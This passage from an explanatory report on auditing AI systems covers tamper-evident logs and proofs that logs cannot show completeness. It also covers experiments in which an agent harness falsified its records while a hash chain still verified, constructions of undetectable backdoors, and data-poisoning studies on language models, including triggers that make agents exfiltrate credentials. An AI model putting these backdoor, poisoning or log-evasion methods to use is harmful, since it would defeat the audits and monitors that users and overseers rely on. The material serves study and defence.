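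t(i) = MAC(k(i), x(i)), then k(i+1) = F(k(i))

MAC (message authentication code) is the function that produces the tag, and F is a function that is impractical to reverse. A verifier elsewhere keeps the first key, k(1), and can compute all the others from it. An intruder who arrives after entry 5,000 finds only k(5001), so he can write whatever he likes from then on but cannot produce a valid tag for a changed version of entry 4,000.

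*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) offers a similar guarantee that an attacker cannot change or destroy entries from before the break-in without detection. The attacker also cannot read those entries.

Both schemes assume the machine was honest until the break-in. A lender that planned to cheat from the start could keep a copy of k(1). Forward integrity therefore protects the lender from an intruder or a manager who gains access late much better than it protects an auditor from the lender. Crosby and Wallach assume instead that the log's owner may be dishonest from the first entry, which fits an audit better.

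### Merkle trees and the cost of a proof

An auditor who holds the last hash of a chain has to recompute the chain from a given entry to the end to confirm that the entry belongs to it. In a log of a million entries, that takes half a million steps on average. At 32 bytes a step, the lender would have to send her about 16 megabytes to prove that a single decision is in the log.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The logger hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left at the top. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, illustrates this with four records. If we call their hashes a, b, c and d, the pair hashes are ab and cd, and the top hash is abcd. A change to any record changes every hash above it, including the top one.

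Suppose the auditor holds abcd and wants proof that record 3 is in the log. The lender sends her the record along with d and ab. She hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result equals abcd, the record is in the log. The proof took two hashes for four records, and every doubling of the log adds only one more:

number of hashes = log₂(n), rounded up

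For a log of a million entries, a proof needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes, plus the entry itself. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, a proof from a log of 80 million events took about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

A lender with two histories could still pass a membership check by proving that an entry is in one of them, so Crosby and Wallach add a proof that links two checkpoints. Given the top hashes from Monday and Friday, the lender must supply a small set of hashes from which the auditor can recompute both. If she succeeds, everything in Monday's log is still in Friday's, in the same order.

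Crosby and Wallach's tree also helps when the lender deletes log entries at the end of their retention period, which would otherwise look just like tampering. Each hash in the tree can carry a label, such as the latest date among the entries below it. The lender can replace an old branch with its hash and label, and the auditor can then check that everything in the missing branch was older than the cut-off. This works only if the dates were right when the entries went in.

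### Why a perfect seal cannot show that a log is complete

Chains, tags and trees all protect a log's integrity, but not its completeness. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the audited party's own entries cannot establish that every action met a policy. The proof has these premises:

- The audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave actions out, but it never records an action it did not take.
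- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway under another team's control, accurately records what passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter those records.
- The auditor applies a rule that sees only the records. The rule is sound, which means that it never declares a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted.
- Whatever actually happened, the audited party could also have taken one more action that broke the policy without changing any independent record.

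The lender example illustrates the proof. The lender claims that every decision in March came from a model version that had passed its tests, and its log contains three decisions, all from a tested version. Those may have been the only decisions, or an untested version may have made a fourth that the system never recorded. The log is the same in both cases, so the chain, signatures and checkpoints are the same too, and any rule that reads only these records must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a fourth decision, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

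A sound rule must never be wrong. This is a stricter standard than that of ordinary audits, where auditors often work from samples and accept some risk of error. Zhao and colleagues do not consider sampling. An auditor might still reasonably believe that the lender's log is complete, for instance because she has watched the system run, but her belief would not be based on the signatures and hashes.

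The premise that the audited party never invents actions is generous, but the impossibility result holds without it, because a party that can also fabricate entries has more ways to produce the same log. The lender can address the last premise, though, by sending every decision through a system that someone else controls and that keeps its own record.

### Three verdicts on one email policy

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with a fictional firm whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm says a person approves every external email. To make this claim checkable, they narrow it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before each email was sent, a signed-in person must have approved a grant, a recorded permission that names the recipient and contains the attachment's hash. The agent keeps a log, an authorization server records the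 grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

A claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records cover every email in its scope and that each email met the policy. It is contradicted if the records establish even one violation. Otherwise, it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

The three records agree for one email. The server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. That email met the policy, but the records would support the claim about March only if every other delivery also matched a grant.

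Another email went to a press address on 6 March. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server has no grant for it. The agent's log shows that somebody clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but that doesn't count because the agent's own interface recorded it and the policy requires a grant from the server. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, this one email contradicts the claim, however many others had approval.

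A third email also has no grant on record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The verdict on this email is undecidable, because a grant may have been lost with the log. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

In the last example, the agent's signed and chained log passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email, but nobody can tell whether the agent sent it, so the verdict is again undecidable.

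### The test with 28 false records

Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) on the harness, the software that runs an AI agent, calls tools for it and usually writes the record of what it did. The experimenters added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify that record while it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

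The experimenters also kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded the traffic between harness and model, the processes that started and the files that changed. They compared this ledger with the record, counting anything missing from the record as an omission and anything that appeared only in the record as a fabrication. They found all 28 falsehoods this way.

The chain was almost certain to score zero, because the harness computed its hashes over text that was already false. The ledger's perfect score came from a test that Dai and colleagues call the easiest, because they knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed their comparison rules before the runs and then altered 66 records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations, and its check for fabrications raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Each task lasted at most seven minutes, so the result may not carry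 over to agents that work for days.

An attacker who knows the rules does better. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false text that the comparison would miss. The comparison caught every attempt that used newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. A one-line fix stopped every attempt in the next round, but it also caused false alarms on two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

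A harness can also give the model false information. In another experiment, the experimenters changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the ledger's copy of the traffic. The ledger still revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had separately recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded.

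### Comparing the controls

Four controls appear in these studies, and each leaves a different gap.

| Control | What it does | What gets past it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | Prevents later changes and deletions | Entries that were false or missing from the start | Nobody at the lender can switch it off |
| Outside checkpoints | Expose later changes to older entries | Edits before the next checkpoint; missing entries | An outsider keeps and compares the checkpoints |
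| Separate writers | Produce a record that the audited party cannot edit | Events that bypass the second writer | The second writer is independent |
| Reconciliation of two records | Exposes missing and invented entries | Events missing from both records; the same error in both | Shared identifiers, and matching rules fixed in advance |

Append-only storage and checkpoints are the cheap options. Bindschaedler and colleagues combined a hash chain, Merkle trees and checkpoints on a public blockchain, and their system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history in their tests. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and the checkpoints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. They state that completeness is not one of its goals. They consider the blockchain unnecessary in many cases, because write-once storage with hash chains is enough for internal audits, and a timestamping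 service may suit two parties who already trust the same one. The blockchain is therefore useful for parties who have not agreed on anyone to trust.

A separate log writer helps only if the party under suspicion doesn't control it. The ledger of Dai and colleagues is independent of the harness, but the organisation that runs the agent controls the ledger. This is enough for a lender that suspects its own software, but an auditor who suspects the lender would need a copy that the lender cannot tamper with. Dai and colleagues tested one such source by retrieving the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly.

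Our lender built its own scoring model, so no outside provider has copies, but the lender could use other records. The bank that pays out its loans has a record of every approval that led to a payment, and a mailing company could keep a list of the rejection letters. These records would reveal a missing decision, but they don't contain the score, so they wouldn't reveal a false score that the system had recorded from the start.

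The lender could also make an unrecorded decision useless. Public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity are meant to work this way. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *RFC 9162*, the specification for these logs, that browsers and other software are eventually intended to refuse certificates that do not appear in a log, which would force issuers to record them all. The lender's bank could similarly refuse to pay out a loan without a short Merkle proof that the decision is in the log. Rejections need no payment, so the rejection letter could include the proof for the applicant to check.

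### When an accident and an omission leave the same gap

Suppose the bank paid out 412 loans in March, but the lender's log contains only 410 approvals. The disk may have been full for a few seconds, causing the system to drop two entries, or the manager may have switched off logging while he approved loans for two friends. The auditor would have the same 410 entries, valid chain and bank statement in either case.

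The argument about the two Marches also applies to intent. If an accident and a deliberate omission would leave identical records, no rule based only on those records can reliably tell them apart. Reconciliation shows the auditor that two entries are missing, but she needs other evidence to find the cause, such as disk alerts or a record of who changed the logging settings. Even a disk alert would not prove that the omission was accidental, since the manager could have filled the disk himself.

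A selective gap in a log can be accidental, because ordinary software sometimes omits particular kinds of records. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, had lost material in 19 of 28 runs without any interference. Some of the loss followed a clear pattern. When the model requests several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection.

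Reading the log carefully doesn't help much either. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether records from aider were faithful accounts of the runs. One model labeled as unfaithful 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest records. The other labeled as unfaithful 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it accepted incomplete records more often than honest ones.

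## What proofs say about backdoors that cannot be found

An honest model and a backdoored one can look the same to an inspector. Suppose the lender's contractor delivers a scoring model that passes every test in the validation gate but also approves anyone who holds a secret key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use almost the same example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, where a malicious firm trains a bank's loan model, then charges customers to learn which digits of their application to change so that the bank approves them. The paper proves that for some kinds of model, nobody can detect such a backdoor by examining the model without breaking widely trusted cryptography.

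### The inspection game

The definition of "undetectable" compares an honest training program, which returns an ordinary model, with a malicious one, which returns a model and a key. Anyone with the key can flip the model's decision by slightly changing an application.

The comparison works like a game. Someone tosses a coin, runs one of the two programs, and gives the resulting model to an inspector, who must say which program produced it. She could guess and be right half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector does noticeably better:

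|Pr[A(clean) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

Here A is the inspector's procedure and 1 is the verdict "backdoored". A gap of 0.02 would let her win 51% of the time. "Negligible" means the gap shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the key) grows. "Efficient" means the procedure's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The definition covers every efficient procedure, including any that nobody has invented yet.

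An inspector, like an attacker, may have black-box or white-box access. White-box access here includes the weights and the training data, but neither kind of access reveals the key.

### A backdoor made from digital signatures

A digital signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the private key, nobody has a practical way to sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

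The contractor takes a finished model h and adds a signature check. The check divides each application into three parts: the main contents w, one bit y for the decision the customer wants, and a space σ for a signature.

- If σ is a valid signature on w and y, the model returns decision y.
- Otherwise, it returns whatever h returns.

The contractor signs a paying customer's application and hides the signature in digits that nobody reads closely, such as the pence in declared amounts. An inspector who submits ten million applications will see only h's decisions unless she forges a signature. The construction works for any kind of model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse.

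Even if the lender caught ten of these applications, it could not make another. Retraining may not help either. The check returns "no" for every ordinary application, so in most natural versions the gradient for its weights is zero and training doesn't change them. A lender that starts its monthly retraining from the contractor's weights would therefore keep the backdoor.

Someone with white-box access may be able to find the check, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it from people who look inside the model. The backdoor also requires an application long enough to hold a signature, usually several hundred bits. A form with thirty short fields has little room for one, but attaching scanned documents provides plenty.

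### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box result covers models trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that passes the input through many random cosine functions and learns how to weight them:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the application as a list of numbers, and a positive sign means approval. The training program draws each list gᵢ from a normal distribution and each shift bᵢ at random, then keeps them fixed and learns only the weights wᵢ.

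The malicious contractor picks a secret list k and draws every gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is almost exactly a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an application then flips the sign of every cosine. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.10, the cosine is about 0.81. If gᵢ·k is 3.5, adding k raises the sum to 3.60 and the cosine becomes about −0.81. The weighted sum of the cosines therefore changes sign too, which turns a rejection into an approval.

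Lists drawn this way lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes, but only someone who knows the direction of k can see them. Distinguishing such lists from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The theorem assumes that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same assumption.

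The proof shows that an inspector who could recognise backdoored models could be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The problem is to tell whether given lists of numbers are ordinary or layered. Suppose somebody uses such lists as the gᵢ, trains the weights honestly and gives the model to the inspector. If she could recognise backdoored models, he could learn from her verdict whether the lists were layered.

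The contractor uses the agreed data and training program, and tampers only with the random numbers. But anyone who sees one application before and after the change can easily copy his backdoor, by subtracting one from the other to get k. A second white-box construction covers a simple kind of neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

### Which audits the theorem rules out

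The two constructions defeat different audits.

| Audit | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy tests on holdout data | Cannot find it | Cannot find it |
| Submitting chosen applications | Cannot find it | Cannot find it |
| Reading the structure and weights | May find it | Cannot find it |
| Proof that the contractor ran the agreed training program | Exposes the added check | Not enough, because he did run it |
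| The same proof, with random numbers he cannot choose | Exposes the added check | Prevents it |

The last two rows concern how the contractor made the model, which the theorem leaves open to audit. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, that the contractor could prove he drew them properly, or that several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest. Such proofs cost the contractor considerably more computation than the training itself. They also suit a lender that only rents computing power. A lender that hires a contractor for his expertise lets him choose the training program, and then has no agreed program to check against. (Attested training, where hardware or software signs a statement of what ran, is a related control that comes up later.)

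### How much the key is worth

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) question how much the random-number backdoor adds to a model's existing weaknesses. Many models have unplanned weak spots, where a small change to an input flips the decision. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their key needs much smaller changes than these natural weak spots do. But according to Bogdanov and colleagues, an outsider without the key can efficiently flip decisions with even smaller changes than the key's holder needs. If so, the lender's exposure comes mostly from its choice of model and would have been nearly as great with an honest contractor.

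One backdoor for deep networks gives the key holder a real advantage, yet even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of telling the backdoored model from an honest one. The key lets its holder change an input substantially while leaving the output almost the same. For example, a key holder could alter every number on a form by one unit and keep nearly the same score. The backdoor requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers.

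*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide a backdoor in pre-trained image classifiers, which are closer to the models in ordinary use than those covered by the 2022 white-box result. That result applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and pre-trained models have no such known distribution to compare against. The new construction relies on a computational assumption.

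### Results for language models

A 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues extends white-box undetectability to language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the construction far from practical, and note that even its models without backdoors must contain scrambled circuits. An inspector who found such a circuit in a normal language model would have reason to be suspicious.

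*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) shows a limit on what an attacker can do through training data alone. It considers attackers who can convey the trigger rule to the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with 1,000 such examples can learn it by running the same training. Such an attacker therefore cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for a defender with as many examples to learn.

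Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules with secret keys. The attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstruction rose together when the key was a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem.

This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, because the attackers have different access. A broker who plants a trigger through the repayment labels of invented borrowers is close to Kaneko's case. The contractor controls the random numbers and can edit the weights directly, so the limit doesn't apply to him. Even against the broker, the lender could use the result to reconstruct the rule only if it had examples it already knew to contain the trigger, and a lender with no suspicion has none.

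### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A lender that can make any backdoor useless may not need to know whether its model has one. One method is to run the model on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs. This works if the noise is larger than the change the key makes. But a contractor who knows the noise level can design a key that makes larger changes, and heavier noise makes ordinary decisions worse.

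*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a better approach, which is to remove a backdoor's effects without finding the backdoor, and compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. Its example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30 modulo 100, the user picks a random number, say 64, and asks the program for 20 + 64, which is 84, and 30 − 64, which is 66 modulo 100. The user then asks for 84 + 66, which is 50 modulo 100. The three answers are all correct together at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

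The same idea can protect a scoring model if the true scores are close to a linear function of the application's contents. The lender replaces the customer's application with several random ones that each look ordinary, and combines the model's scores for them to get the customer's score. The secret key is then very unlikely to appear in any application the model scores. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of this result for near-linear and near-polynomial relationships, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees.

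These assumptions concern how applicants repay, so a dishonest contractor cannot make them false. But the lender has to know that they hold, and a lender that knew repayment was nearly linear might fit a linear model itself. The method is worthwhile only when it takes fewer resources than training a new model.

Another option is to inspect each application as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a defender sees a model and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. An efficient defence exists for every class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size. The positive result requires the attack to work for a randomly chosen trigger, whereas our contractor picks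 his own.

### Backdoors in a model's structure

A backdoor can also sit in a model's architecture, the arrangement of operations that turns an input into an output. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a typical design, in which a hidden branch runs alongside the normal path. The branch outputs zero until the trigger appears, then overrides the normal result. The signature backdoor is similar, since its check also runs beside the original model.

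Retraining does not remove the branch, because its logic does not depend on learned weights. Childress and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers reset every weight in an image classifier and retrained it on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor planted through poisoned data worked less than 2% of the time. A lender that retrained the contractor's design from scratch, with its own data and random numbers, could therefore still have a backdoored model.

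The lender can compare the delivered structure with the agreed design, and a single extra branch may stand out. An attacker can make the backdoor harder to spot by spreading its logic over many layers. The attacker can also tamper with the compiler, the program that converts the model into a form the computer can run, so that the backdoor doesn't appear in the design files. The lender should therefore inspect the version it will run. Automated scanners have flagged suspicious structures in public model repositories, but Childress and colleagues found no public analysis showing that anyone could trigger them.

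### Why practical backdoors may still be detectable

The theorem proves that undetectable backdoors exist for certain models, but not that the backdoor an attacker actually plants is one of them. Most attackers have no proof that their backdoor is undetectable, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable. Later experiments measure how often detectors find such backdoors.

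An attacker who wants a backdoor with this guarantee can build one with ordinary tools. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) did so in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using two standard scientific Python libraries, and found no difference between clean and backdoored models in their statistical tests. Those tests cannot confirm the theorem, because it covers every efficient test. Most of the tests also used an approximation of the distribution in the proof.

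The guarantee is also weaker for models with few inputs. It describes what happens as the number of inputs grows, and a computer can easily solve lattice problems in thirty dimensions. The proof therefore gives little assurance that a backdoor in a scorer with thirty inputs would stay hidden, though it might give more for a scorer that reads thousands of numbers from an applicant's bank transactions. The key also has to make small changes to numbers, which is difficult when a field holds a category such as an employer's name.

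Finally, the theorem concerns inspection of the model, but the lender can also watch what happens when people use it. If the contractor sold approvals to 300 applicants who would otherwise have been rejected, many of those applicants would probably default, and the lender could look for a pattern in their applications. It could also score every application with a second model from an unrelated supplier and have a person review the cases where the two models strongly disagree.

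## Experiments on data poisoning

A broker who sends applications to our lender can add records but cannot edit its model or choose its random numbers, so his success depends on how many false records it takes to change what the model learns. For a language model, as few as 250 documents among hundreds of millions can be enough, though the number depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

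### Three kinds of poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse for everyone. For example, a lender's competitor could take out loans in the names of apparently prosperous people and default on all of them, so that the lender's next model turns away good customers. An attacker who can edit records can more easily use label flipping, which swaps labels such as "repaid" and "defaulted". According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), label flipping lowers a model's overall performance. The lender would probably notice indiscriminate poisoning in its ordinary accuracy tests, as long as the holdout data were clean.

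Targeted poisoning, such as the broker's original scheme, changes predictions only for chosen cases. Applicants who resemble his clients are a small share of the total, so the model's average accuracy hardly changes.

In backdoor poisoning, the attacker targets cases that contain a trigger. The broker could give his invented borrowers poor finances and the same fictitious employer, then have them all repay. The model might learn that this employer outweighs everything else on the form, and any client who named it would get a loan. Ordinary tests would not reveal this, and any of the broker's records in the holdout set would make the model look more accurate.

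*PoisonForge* (2026) shows that standard tests reveal little about targeted poisoning. The experimenters fine-tuned 12 language models (trained them further on a small data set) to mention a chosen name in certain tasks. With ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average. The success rate exceeded 70% in at least one configuration for 11 of the 12 models. Scores on three common benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original models' scores.

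### An early result on drug doses

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues used existing patient records to train models that predict a patient's weekly dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and poisoned the models by adding false patients to the training data. When false patients made up 20% of the data, the median change in the dose predicted by one type of linear model was 139%, and for a tenth of patients the change was about 359% or more. With 8% false patients, the dose for half of the patients still changed by 75%.

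The same attacks did less damage to a model that predicted interest rates from the records of Lending Club, a platform for loans between individuals. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that this is because a linear model fit the loan data poorly even before the attacks. This offers lenders little reassurance, because a model with large errors has less accuracy to lose.

Researchers at the time usually described an attacker's power as a share of the training data. For language models, which learn from text gathered across the web, even a small share is a lot of text. An attacker who needed 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments) would have to plant 260 million tokens. But planting material on the web can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public data set of captioned images,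 at about $60.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, which made eight set-ups. They ran each set-up three times with 100, three times with 250 and three times with 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data.

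The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured success by how much the trigger increased the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase above 50 meant noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

Those 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model trained on the usual amount of text. The larger model was no safer, even though it had over 20 times as much clean text for each poisoned document.

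Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for this backdoor to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

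Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had learned to switch languages, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that varied with how the team had mixed in the poison. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Training against the specific behaviour worked much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, but a defender must work out what the backdoor does before writing such examples.

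The main attack by Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish, which is disruptive but does not steal data, and the largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but notes that it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

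### Replications and challenges from 2026

More complicated behaviour seems to need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times so that it would secretly upload the user's credentials from a chosen year onwards. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. This supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

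An attacker can also use too much poisoned data. Once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which makes them easier to detect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command even after normal fine-tuning on clean data. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. This result comes from a single training run. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the rate for the same trigger rose to 20%. With the same share of text poisoned, a different trigger, a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's computer, reached 93%.

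It's still unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the file-path attack worked on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed 15 or fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples, while one with 1.5 billion needed 23.

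*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models kept less of the effect of poisoned data after fine-tuning on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest under 15%. The poisoned data favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, it raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered this to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model that was never poisoned.

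*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the fixed-count result. The researchers fine-tuned models on harmless-looking answers that carried a hidden preference, for example for Catholicism. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both sets were 40% poisoned, so this attack depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the count.

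A plausible explanation is that clean data contain no examples of a rare trigger, so training on them barely changes how the model responds to it. Ordinary text does affect a model's opinions on religion, so it can dilute poison that targets them. Clean data can even help an attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small poisoned set which failed to plant a backdoor by itself could succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples helped the model identify the trigger as the feature that went with the bad behaviour.

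Indiscriminate damage also depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much the perplexity of language models on clean text rose as the poisoned share ε grew. The increase roughly followed a power law:

Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a

The experimenters fitted the constants C and a to the results. They prove that the exponent a should generally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around a well-behaved optimum, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured values of a were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

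If these patterns carry over to credit scoring, collecting more honest applications would dilute the effect of the competitor's defaults, and probably of the broker's attempt to improve the scores of a whole type of customer. It would help much less against a fictitious employer that nobody else names. But these 2026 experiments used language models and one image classifier, so the lender cannot use 250, or any other number from them, as its own threshold.

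### Why spot checks miss poison

An obvious precaution is to read a sample of the data. Souly and colleagues report the size of their largest training set in tokens, but at a round 1,000 tokens per document it would hold 260 million documents. With 250 poisoned, one document in 1,040,000 is bad. The probability that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.0096

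That is about 1%. Reviewers would need to read about 3.1 million documents to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document. At one document a minute, this would take one person almost 30 years of full-time work.

The lender has far less data, so sampling works better. If 250 of its 50,000 applications are fake, a random sample of 500 has a 92% chance of including at least one. But the reviewer also has to recognise it. If the broker fills in his forms so carefully that she spots only one fake in ten, her chance of finding any falls to 22%.

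### What the defences achieved

Filtering removes a good deal of planted text, though mostly for reasons unrelated to poison. Graf and colleagues simulated comments on web pages and followed them through the steps that turn a web crawl into training data. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters:

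0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So about 0.13% of attempts would reach the training set. Pages with natural comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, which suggests that filtering depended on the whole page rather than the poison. An attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the final set, which is feasible with automated posting.

Some developers have a model rewrite training text before it is used. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

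An AI judge can do better if the poison is visible. Draganov and colleagues' judge found every example of a well-known backdoor that used a strange trigger word, but it also flagged 6% of the examples without it. When the poison was a hidden preference, a judge with a full description of the attack found at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Looking at examples one by one may be the wrong approach for such attacks, because no single example contains anything objectionable.

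Outlier detectors look for records that differ from the rest. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three such detectors and an AI judge on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best configuration missed most of them and had an F1 score of 0.378. A score of 1 would mean that it found every poisoned example and flagged nothing else.

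Trimming, the method that Jagielski and colleagues proposed, removes suspicious records during training:

1. Fit a model to a random subset of the records.
2. Keep the records that the model predicts best.
3. Fit a new model to those, and repeat until the error stops changing.

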